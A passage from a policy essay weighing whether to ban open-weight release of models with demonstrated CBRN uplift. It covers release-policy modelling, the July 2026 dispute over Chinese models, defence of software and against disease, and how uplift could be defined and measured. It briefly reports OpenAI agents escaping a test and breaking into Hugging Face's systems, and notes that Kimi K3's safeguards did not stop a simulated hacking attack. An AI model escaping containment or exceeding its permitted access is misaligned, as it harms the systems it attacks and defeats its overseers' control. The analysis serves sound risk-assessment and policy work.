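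### Who is delayed

The chance that "someone else" causes the harm anyway depends on who that is, because a state laboratory and a lone amateur have different alternatives. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic misusers mostly use what is easily available. Defenders are the many organisations and individuals who could use the model for protection.

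Commey compares four release policies. The developer can keep the weights and offer hosted or gated use (controlled access), give selected defenders the model early and publish it later (a defender-first window), publish at once with default safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits, then subtracts the harm from misuse and a one-time amount for losses that come from being unable to recall the model. Later years count for less than earlier ones.

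Under controlled access, each group has a constant yearly rate of finding an adequate substitute, whether through theft, distillation, a bought account or another developer's release. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. A group with rate λ has the capability for a share λ ÷ (λ + ρ) of discounted future time, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, that share is 73 per cent for adversaries and 67 per cent for defenders. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

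This result supports open release less than it may seem to. It addresses who has access for longer, but not how much harm or good they do with it. It also omits opportunistic misusers, who have few ways to get a substitute and so gain almost the full capability when a developer releases a model. Many of the people CBRN testers worry about are novices of this kind, and restriction probably delays them most.

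Defenders can also be the faster group. In one of Commey's cases, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2 a year. Publication then adds about 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries as to the defenders over one year. Biology could resemble this case if developers gave vetted laboratories quick access to their closed models.

#### The threshold for open release

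A simplified version of the calculation, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, gives an exact threshold. The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm controlled access prevents, so open release looks better as their rate rises. Suppose first that adversaries would never find a substitute, and call the advantage of controlled access in that case D. Call the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start H, and let θ = D ÷ H. Open release then becomes the better policy when adversaries' rate exceeds

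λ* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ).

With a discount rate of 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so open release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. With θ at 0.8, that falls to about eight and a half months. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. This happens when opportunistic misuse or the permanent cost of release outweighs the benefits of openness even before counting harm from sophisticated adversaries. That could well be true of a model that gave novices serious help with a contagious weapon. If the benefits of openness are very large, open release can be better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

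A defender-first window helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. In the baseline case, selected defenders need about five months on average, and a window of 1.72 years gives them roughly a 72 per cent chance of being first. If they needed two years on average and adversaries needed three months, a one-year window would succeed only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited window would succeed no more than one time in nine. Software defenders can sometimes issue a patch in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a short window might achieve little against a biological threat.

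#### What the rankings mean

Commey's full comparison uses a curved harm function, in which a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionately more damage than a small one. The table shows each policy's baseline result, where less negative is better, and the share of 2,048 input combinations in which that policy ranked first.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Combinations won |
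|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The 43.6 per cent in the last column is the share of input combinations in which safeguarded open release came out best, not the probability that it is the right policy. Commey chose a range for each of thirteen inputs and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges. In the real world the combinations may not be equally likely, and nobody has estimated how likely any of them is. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen. With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ones it came out best in 32.3 per cent, nearly as many as safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

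Even within the original ranges, the results vary widely around the average. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. Someone deciding whether to release a model with evidence of CBRN uplift should look at the high end of that range, and perhaps beyond it.

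The baseline ranking also depends on the assumed cost of irreversibility, which is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. If this cost were nearly twice as large, about 0.73, controlled access would rank above immediate safeguarded release. At about three times the baseline figure, controlled access would also rank above the defender-first window. Commey leaves the social cost of a catastrophe for the user to supply, so the calculation cannot settle whether a permanent release is worth the risk of catastrophe.

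The discount rate deserves similar caution. At 0.35 a year, harm ten years from now counts for only 3 per cent of the same harm today. That is steep for a decision about copies that will last indefinitely, and Commey did not vary the rate. The one-time penalty for irreversibility could make up for this, but only if whoever sets it includes the distant harm. The paper is most useful for showing which facts a release decision depends on, but several of them, including how quickly real adversaries find substitutes, have not been measured.

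### Permanent losses from withholding

The argument for waiting has so far assumed that delay only loses a year's benefits. Sunstein points out that irreversible harms can follow from every option, including regulation. The OECD gives climate policy as an example. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover on controls it may not need, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent.

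Withholding a model could cause permanent losses, including by entrenching power. A few companies or governments with sole control of the best models could make customers dependent on them and shape the rules in their favour, and publishing the weights later might not restore competition. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and its hold on users whether or not it improves security, so developers may prefer more restriction than the public should want. They can also prefer too little when publishing helps them undercut a rival and other people are harmed by misuse.

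The other permanent loss comes from defences that arrive too late. If researchers needed an open model to develop a treatment, and an outbreak came before the model was released, releasing it afterwards would not bring back the people who had died. How often defenders need open weights rather than vetted access to a closed model is an empirical question. Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about preparation applies only where defenders can make progress without published weights.

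Commey's baseline assigns no permanent cost to controlled access. Other calculations include one, for events such as a breach at the provider, political capture or a failure that affects many users at once. In those, controlled access was the best option in 25.8 per cent of combinations when this cost was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 per cent when it was in the highest quarter.

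These losses weaken the argument from irreversibility but don't overturn it. In the worked example, waiting is ahead by 10.5, so it remains the better choice only if the expected permanent loss from a year's delay is below 10.5. A 1 per cent chance of losing 500 would leave waiting ahead, at 80.5 against 75, but a chance above 2.1 per cent would make release the better choice. Anyone who argues against release because it is permanent therefore also has to estimate the permanent losses from delay, and cannot assume by default that withholding is safe.

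However, a developer accepts the whole risk of release once it publishes, while the losses from withholding generally build up over time, and the developer can stop adding to them by publishing. A delay of a few months is unlikely to entrench anyone's power for good, but a delay of ten years might. Option value is therefore a better argument for a temporary hold with a review date than for a ban without one.

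Option value is also a weaker argument for a ban once tests have demonstrated uplift. It matters mainly before the tests, when a developer does not yet know whether a model is dangerous. If the tests settle that question, the case for withholding the weights rests mostly on the expected harm from publication. In the worked example, withholding is clearly better because a dangerous model is certain to cause harm of 500 against remaining benefits of 90. A real model with demonstrated uplift might never contribute to an attack. With the same figures, publication would do more harm than good on average only if the chance that it led to the harm exceeded 18 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent for a harm of 50,000. Waiting could still be worthwhile after tests demonstrate uplift, because better vaccines, screening or other defences might later make the same weights safe enough to publish.

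## What open access is good for, and whether it helps defenders

How much the public loses when a model's weights are withheld depends on what people could do with them that they could not do with the same model on a hosted service, such as studying its internals or using it on data that must stay on site. Help with ordinary writing or coding hardly counts, because closed models provide it too. A ban on releasing dangerous models would leave other open models in circulation, so the public would lose only what the banned models could do that the remaining ones could not.

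### Research and outside scrutiny

Researchers who study a closed model cannot be sure what they are studying, because its developer can change it without telling them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. A hosted service also adds hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer. It often returns only text, without the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers, which a researcher would need to judge the model's confidence in a medical diagnosis, for example.

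Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough for showing that an ability exists, or for generating solutions that someone can check. Researchers could in principle compare closed models reliably if companies kept old versions available and disclosed more about their systems. But tracing how a model computes its answers requires the weights, and sometimes the training data or code.

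Safety testers face similar limits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, whose weights were not yet public. UK AISI says some of its safety research needs open weights. Tse and colleagues add that publishing weights lets regulators, civil society groups and other developers check a company's safety claims.

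A company could instead give chosen researchers its weights, or run their experiments for them. This would meet much of the scientific need, but the company would be choosing its own auditors. A ban would also prevent less research where scientists can use weaker open models, as they can for many questions about how language models work. Weaker models are less useful for studying abilities that only the strongest models have, and those abilities may matter most for keeping future systems under control.

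### Privacy, price and power

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from an online community of enthusiasts to find out why people run models themselves. Members wanted privacy, freedom to experiment, and a model that no company could change or withdraw. Some also wanted to avoid refusals they found excessive. Difficult software put people off, as did closed models' better performance in some areas, including multilingual work. The discussions end in January 2025 and come from keen users, so they are better evidence of motives than of how many people share them.

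Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. Anyone with enough chips can host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running it. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Tom's Hardware reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had cut its AI spending nearly in half by using GLM-5.2 and Kimi, even as it used AI more.

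The largest open models are a partial exception, because they need so many expensive chips. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot charges more for Kimi K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

Open weights matter for poorer countries because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without open weights, communities with few resources risk exclusion from AI's benefits. But most people in these countries could run only the smaller models, which are less likely to fall under a ban on CBRN uplift. They might lose more from unreliable access. In June 2026, the US government's order against Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think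 tank R Street, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not commit to a technology that Washington can switch off, and will use Chinese models instead.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that open weights would let the US military hire a different company to maintain an AI system. It compares this with an aircraft programme in which the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion below the winner's because the bidder had not fully met the requirements for open, modular design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise credits open models with distributing power and reducing single points of failure.

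Critics cited by Lee and colleagues doubt that open releases spread power very far, because developers rarely share profits or decisions when they release a model, and developing such models still takes a data centre. An open release gives the developer less power over its customers, but it leaves chip makers and cloud companies as powerful as before and may bring them more business.

### The dispute of July 2026

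Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of building web pages, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials were again weighing restrictions on Chinese models. Officials had considered blacklisting several Chinese AI companies the year before, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped them. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts that on 22 July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot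 denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable had come out too late to have made much difference to K3.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s and says they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control. It admits that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but concludes that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights".

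The open-weights letter had 25 companies as signatories on its first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. The total was 235 on 2 August, according to Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development*, and a later copy of the letter on Microsoft's website lists about 270.

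Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Anthropic had not signed the letter, and some people had accused it of wanting open models banned to protect its business. Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked the government to keep powerful chips from China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). He thought the tests would have to be global, and that China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

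The White House backed off after the outcry, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. In November the Commerce Department did issue a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, which the Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule makes it harder for those companies to train models, but does not stop Americans from downloading them.

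#### Using foreign models and releasing dangerous ones

The July dispute was mostly about whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models. McGuire supports banning businesses from using them because he fears the models will write flawed code for American companies. He would exempt American open models and would not punish individuals who download a Chinese one. Amodei objects that such a ban would not affect attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

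A ban on releasing dangerous models would apply to developers, before any copies existed, and would cover American and Chinese models alike. Someone could consistently support this ban and oppose a ban on companies using Chinese models, or the reverse. Coinbase's savings, for example, are a reason to let companies use Chinese models, but not a reason to publish a model that helps people make weapons.

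The letter and the reply both leave open whether to ban the release of models with demonstrated CBRN uplift. The letter opposes prohibiting open weights in general but praises openness for allowing "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei asks for tests but doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails them. Just Security goes further and would keep any model off the US market until it passed its tests.

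#### Who would gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. It needs new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, another signatory, builds products on other companies' models and benefits when those models get cheaper.

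Anthropic earns its money from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* put its valuation at $965 billion in May, ahead of a planned public offering. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. OpenAI had interests on both sides, since it has published an open model but mainly sells closed ones. It had signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition.

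These motives are good reasons to ask for independent evidence, but they do not show who is right. Such evidence is most needed for the letter's argument that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open weights provide them. Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more.

### Defending software

The best-documented case for open access comes from Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models because it hosts many of them. In July, AI agents broke into its systems, and OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open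 model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending stolen passwords or the attackers' data to another company.

Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could have avoided the problem by approving security teams in advance, although the data would still have gone to an outside provider. Because the attackers used closed models, the incident shows how open weights can help a defender but not how much they help attackers.

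R Street offers a second case. In April, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open models, Aisle by running many of them in parallel. They searched the same software, which may have been easier once people knew it contained serious flaws. If the result holds more generally, withholding one model does little to limit access to this ability, but attackers can combine open models too.

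Defenders of software do have a structural advantage. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and when its maker fixes one, it can send the fix to every user almost immediately and at almost no cost. A better model can therefore make software permanently safer if defenders use it first. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to do this before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This supports delaying open release rather than ruling it out.

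A fix protects users only after someone writes it and they install it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Linux project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably found with AI, and maintainers have to deal with each one. Other attacks don't depend on such flaws. The hacker who wiped Romania's land registry that month reportedly got in with valid login details.

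Open models are already capable enough at hacking to matter to defenders. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, weakly protected systems. Stout, a free-market policy analyst, argues that these systems need open models most, because a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices and a cheap local model could spot phishing or check activity logs. This is a good argument for publishing small defensive models, but a much weaker one for publishing the models that are best at attacking.

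Broad access seems likely to favour defenders of well-maintained software over time, and attackers where updates are slow. Nobody has yet measured the overall balance.

### Defending against disease

Biology lacks most of the advantages that software defenders have. The table compares how each field would respond to a new threat.

| Step | Software flaw | New pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Often before any attack | Often after people fall ill |
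| Remedy | Days or weeks to write a fix | Days to years to design a vaccine |
| Testing | Mostly automatic | Trials in people |
| Production | Free copies | A factory makes every dose |
| Delivery | Download | Clinics, transport and willing patients |

A better AI model might have helped design the Covid-19 vaccines, but design was the step that took the least time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines from large trials until December. By the end of the year the recorded death toll was about 1.8 million, and most of the world was still waiting for a dose. Yet this was the fastest vaccine development in history, and scientists could draw on years of work on related viruses.

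Amodei cites the US vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, to argue that defence against a pandemic takes years even in the best case. He worries that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic viruses with widely available materials. It is well established that defence is slow, but the speed of attack is a prediction, and laboratory work may remain a serious obstacle. Even so, an attacker can spend months preparing in secret, while much of the defence cannot start until someone has identified the disease.

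The best reply from the open side is that defence includes much more than making vaccines after an outbreak. Before any attack, laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in waste water, hospitals can search their records for unusual clusters of illness, and DNA manufacturers can screen orders. Much of this data is confidential, so these organisations may only be able to use models that run on local machines. Researchers can also work in advance on tests, drugs and vaccines for whole families of viruses. Filters that cannot distinguish an incident responder from a hacker may also fail to distinguish a virologist from a terrorist, and a laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to get on a company's list of approved users.

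This reply shows that biological defenders need good open models, but most of the tasks do not require a model that can help make a weapon. A hospital, for example, can search its records with a model that knows little about growing viruses. The programmer antirez, who favours openness, argues that developers could leave certain branches of science out of an open model's training and still make it useful, and that leaks of closed models are the greater danger. The filtering experiments described earlier support his claim about training, but only in small models.

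The difficult cases are those in which defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, such as how a dangerous virus might evade a vaccine. Far fewer laboratories do this work than search patient records, so controlled access could serve many of them if companies approved them quickly and did not favour rich countries. Otherwise, withholding the weights could delay treatments. But a laboratory with the best open model would still need trials and factories, whereas an attacker needs neither. Releasing a model that gives real help with contagious weapons would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders, at least until governments have built up stockpiles, screening and the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

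## What "demonstrated CBRN uplift" means

A law banning the release of models with demonstrated CBRN uplift would have to specify whose performance the model must improve, at which task, by how much and compared with what, and how strong the evidence must be. Depending on these choices, the ban could cover nearly every capable model or hardly any.

### A difference between two success rates

Uplift is the success rate of people who attempt a harmful task with a model, minus that of similar people without it. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts to make a weapon succeed without the model and 3 per cent succeed with it. Someone who wants to ban the model can correctly say that it triples the chance of success, and its developer can correctly say that it adds two percentage points and that 97 per cent of attempts still fail.

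*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. But to estimate the harm from the two-percentage-point increase, a regulator also needs to know how many attempts people would make. The model would add two successful attacks a year if people made 100 attempts a year, but only one every 500 years if they made one attempt a decade. The model could also change the number of attempts. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) suggests that a few well-publicised incidents might inspire many more.

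Small differences are also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent success rate from a 3 per cent one at the usual level of statistical significance. Letting volunteers build weapons would be unethical, so trials have to measure something else, such as the quality of a written plan or success at a harmless laboratory task.

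### Whose success, and at what

The most detailed attempt to settle these choices is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights (2026). It defines the relevant person as someone with a little technical education. For chemistry, that means at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the subject. It excludes complete beginners, who could not act on the model's advice.

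They also leave out skilled people, partly because existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. This reason is weak, because comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't would cancel out their existing knowledge. Their better reason is that most companies' policies are about whether a model creates new threats, and experts are already a threat. Still, a model that raised an expert's chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent would add five percentage points, more than the novice gains in the example above. But there are fewer experts than novices, so either group could account for more of the total risk. A state programme is different because it can hire experts and may have a closed model of its own.

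The choice of task matters as much. A CBRN attack takes several steps, from getting materials to delivery, and fails if any step fails. Suppose there are five steps, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of success, so that about 1 per cent of attempts succeed. A model that made one step certain would raise this to 2.6 per cent, and one that raised every step to 50 per cent would raise it to 3.1 per cent. If one step were impossible, perfect help with the other four would achieve nothing. A law that counted help with any single step would therefore cover models that barely change the chance of a successful attack. Requiring help with every step would miss models that remove the main obstacle.

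Drafters also have to decide which weapons the law covers. In Gupta and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker aimed for at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear one, where the attacker had to obtain material for a bomb and smuggle it across a border. "Nuclear uplift" in their study therefore means help with theft and smuggling, not with building a bomb. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommends assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately. Separate assessment would matter in practice because the only material uplift Gupta and colleagues found was radiological, and a law that treated all four risks alike would respond to that finding as it would to help with a contagious disease.

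### Compared with what

The same model can give a great deal of uplift or almost none, depending on what people could use instead. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a new model whose users succeed in 3 per cent of attempts.

| What people can use instead | Success rate without the new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, but no internet | 0.5% | 2.5 points | 6 |
| The internet, but no AI | 1% | 2 points | 3 |
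| Closed models with safeguards | 1.5% | 1.5 points | 2 |
| The best model already published | 2.8% | 0.2 points | 1.07 |

Comparing the model with books alone exaggerates its effect, since almost anyone planning an attack can go online. Most studies compare it with internet access instead. NTIA concluded in 2024 that no model then available gave any uplift over the internet. Researchers using this baseline today have to keep the comparison group from using AI, including the AI answers in search results. If the baseline is closed models, it should reflect what a misuser could get from them despite refusals and monitoring, which is hard to measure.

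The last two rows of the table reflect the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. It is broader than uplift, because it also depends on how many people try and how well society can defend itself. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

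1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not shown how much risk open models added. They argue that some of the disagreement arose because researchers had covered different steps of the risk analysis. Their framework improved the debate because critics of open models who follow it must compare the risk with a baseline, rather than cite an alarming answer from a chatbot. But it doesn't settle whether that baseline should include the models people already have.

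### Small increases that add up

If the baseline includes models already published, total risk can keep rising through releases that are each legal. Suppose a law bans any model that raises the success rate by at least half a percentage point over the best model already published. The rate starts at 1 per cent, and each new release adds 0.4 points. All of these releases are legal, and after five the rate is 3 per cent. If the law had instead compared every model with the original 1 per cent, it would have blocked the second release.

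Bengio and colleagues' 2026 warning about successive releases concerns this process. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the fixed comparison a "pre-AI" baseline and the moving one a "post-AI" baseline, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should never justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one, a practice it calls a slippery slope.

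Companies can create the same problem for one another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered their competitors' models when judging risk. Some of these organisations may relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They add that companies often cannot tell how capable or well protected a rival's model is.

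The moving baseline measures what a decision about one model would change, while the fixed baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total. A regulator needs both figures. If a misuser can already download an equally capable model, blocking another may prevent very little harm. But even an equally capable model may add some danger, for example if it runs on cheaper hardware or if a misuser can combine it with another model that has different strengths.

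### What counts as proof

The easiest evidence to collect comes from a knowledge test, in which the model answers questions about dangerous or closely related subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one with 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories, written by specialists with doctorates. Developers can easily repeat such a test and compare models, but it measures what the model knows, not what a person can do with the answers. That difference mattered in Gupta and colleagues' study. Reviewers rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the field, which was enough to pass the team's threshold for instruction in all four fields. But the model made people's plans materially better only in the radiological field.

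Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need worst-case testing, which is done on an altered copy of the model, because testing the model as released gives only a lower bound on what it can do. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, since more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. Worst-case testing can be combined with any other method. For example, researchers could give the altered model a knowledge test or have volunteers use it in a controlled trial.

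Of these methods, only a controlled trial measures uplift as defined above. Researchers randomly assign similar people to work with or without the model, and experts score the results without knowing who had it. Recruiting participants takes a lot of effort. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. The experts still had to guess whether the plans would work, because nobody could carry them out.

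#### "Not ruled out" and "demonstrated"

A trial can fail to demonstrate uplift without showing that there is none. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without a model and 7 of another 100 succeed with it. The measured uplift is two percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +9. If the legal limit were five points, the trial would demonstrate a breach only if that whole range were above five, and rule one out only if it were all below. The range includes five, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

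When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic applied those safeguards without having established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. According to Williams and colleagues, the company said it was still working this out, and that doing so takes longer as models get closer to the threshold.

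If Opus 4 had been an open-weight model, a ban that applied whenever the developer could not rule out uplift would have stopped its release. A ban on demonstrated uplift might not have, depending on how much uplift the law required. Gupta and colleagues list a small Anthropic trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group, in which Opus 4 improved results about 2.5-fold. That is demonstrated uplift in the loosest sense, but Anthropic had not shown that the help was large enough to meet its own threshold. A ban that does not state how much uplift it requires would leave the courts to decide whether such a result counts.

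"Not ruled out" is the more cautious standard, but it covers models with very different chances of providing uplift. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could substantially help amateurs at perhaps 35 per cent. Another model might have a 2 per cent chance and still not be ruled out. The standard may also come to cover every leading model. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A ban on demonstrated uplift can miss dangerous models, because a developer that tests less will demonstrate less. A law could set a standard between the two, such as requiring proof that a model is more likely than not to exceed a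 stated limit.

### The laboratories' thresholds

Drafters could borrow a definition from the companies' safety policies, but these differ even on whose uplift counts. The table lists the people described in six CBRN policies as of April 2026, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

| Developer | Less skilled users | More skilled users |
|---|---|---|
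| Amazon | Anyone who is not a subject expert | None described |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Expert-backed teams with moderate resources |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | None described |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Highly skilled groups with ample resources |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education | Experts with doctorates |
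| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Experts |

Anthropic's policy classes someone with a science degree as a beginner, but Amazon's trial would exclude that person as too skilled if the degree were in the relevant subject. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe the people they are worried about. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open weights, have said little in public on the question.

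The baselines differ too. OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares its models with the tools available in 2021, which keeps the comparison fixed. Meta's baseline includes existing AI alongside textbooks and the internet, and Microsoft's includes the open-weight models available at the time, so both rise as models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check, and none reached 25 per cent. A company can use a phrase like "significantly help" because it does the interpreting itself, but a regulator would need a definition that two independent testers would apply in the same way.

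#### The threshold exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues' framework comes closer to this. Some participants wrote an attack plan with the model, and others wrote one using only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored each step and the plan as a whole. The model gives "material uplift" if it improves at least one score by 10 per cent of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The improvement must also be statistically significant after a correction for the number of scores compared.

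In the five-step example, a model that raised the chance of success at one step from 40 to 50 per cent could qualify under this rule, although the overall chance would rise only from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. The rule would not cover a model that raised all five steps to 49 per cent and nearly tripled the overall chance, to 2.8 per cent. The rule suits Amazon's purpose of finding where a model needs work, but a ban should depend more on the overall chance of success.

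For a full finding of uplift, the framework also requires the model to give expert-level, practical instruction and the plans to be reliable enough. Attackers released an agent in about 55 per cent of recorded chemical plots but only 7 per cent of radiological ones, and the team used these rates as the minimum chances of delivering a weapon. Experts gave the chemical plans an 11 per cent chance, which is below the chemical threshold but above the radiological one. The threshold is therefore lower for the kinds of weapon with which past attackers did worst. The reliability requirement also covers only plans made with the model's help, so it measures how good they are, not how much the model improved them.

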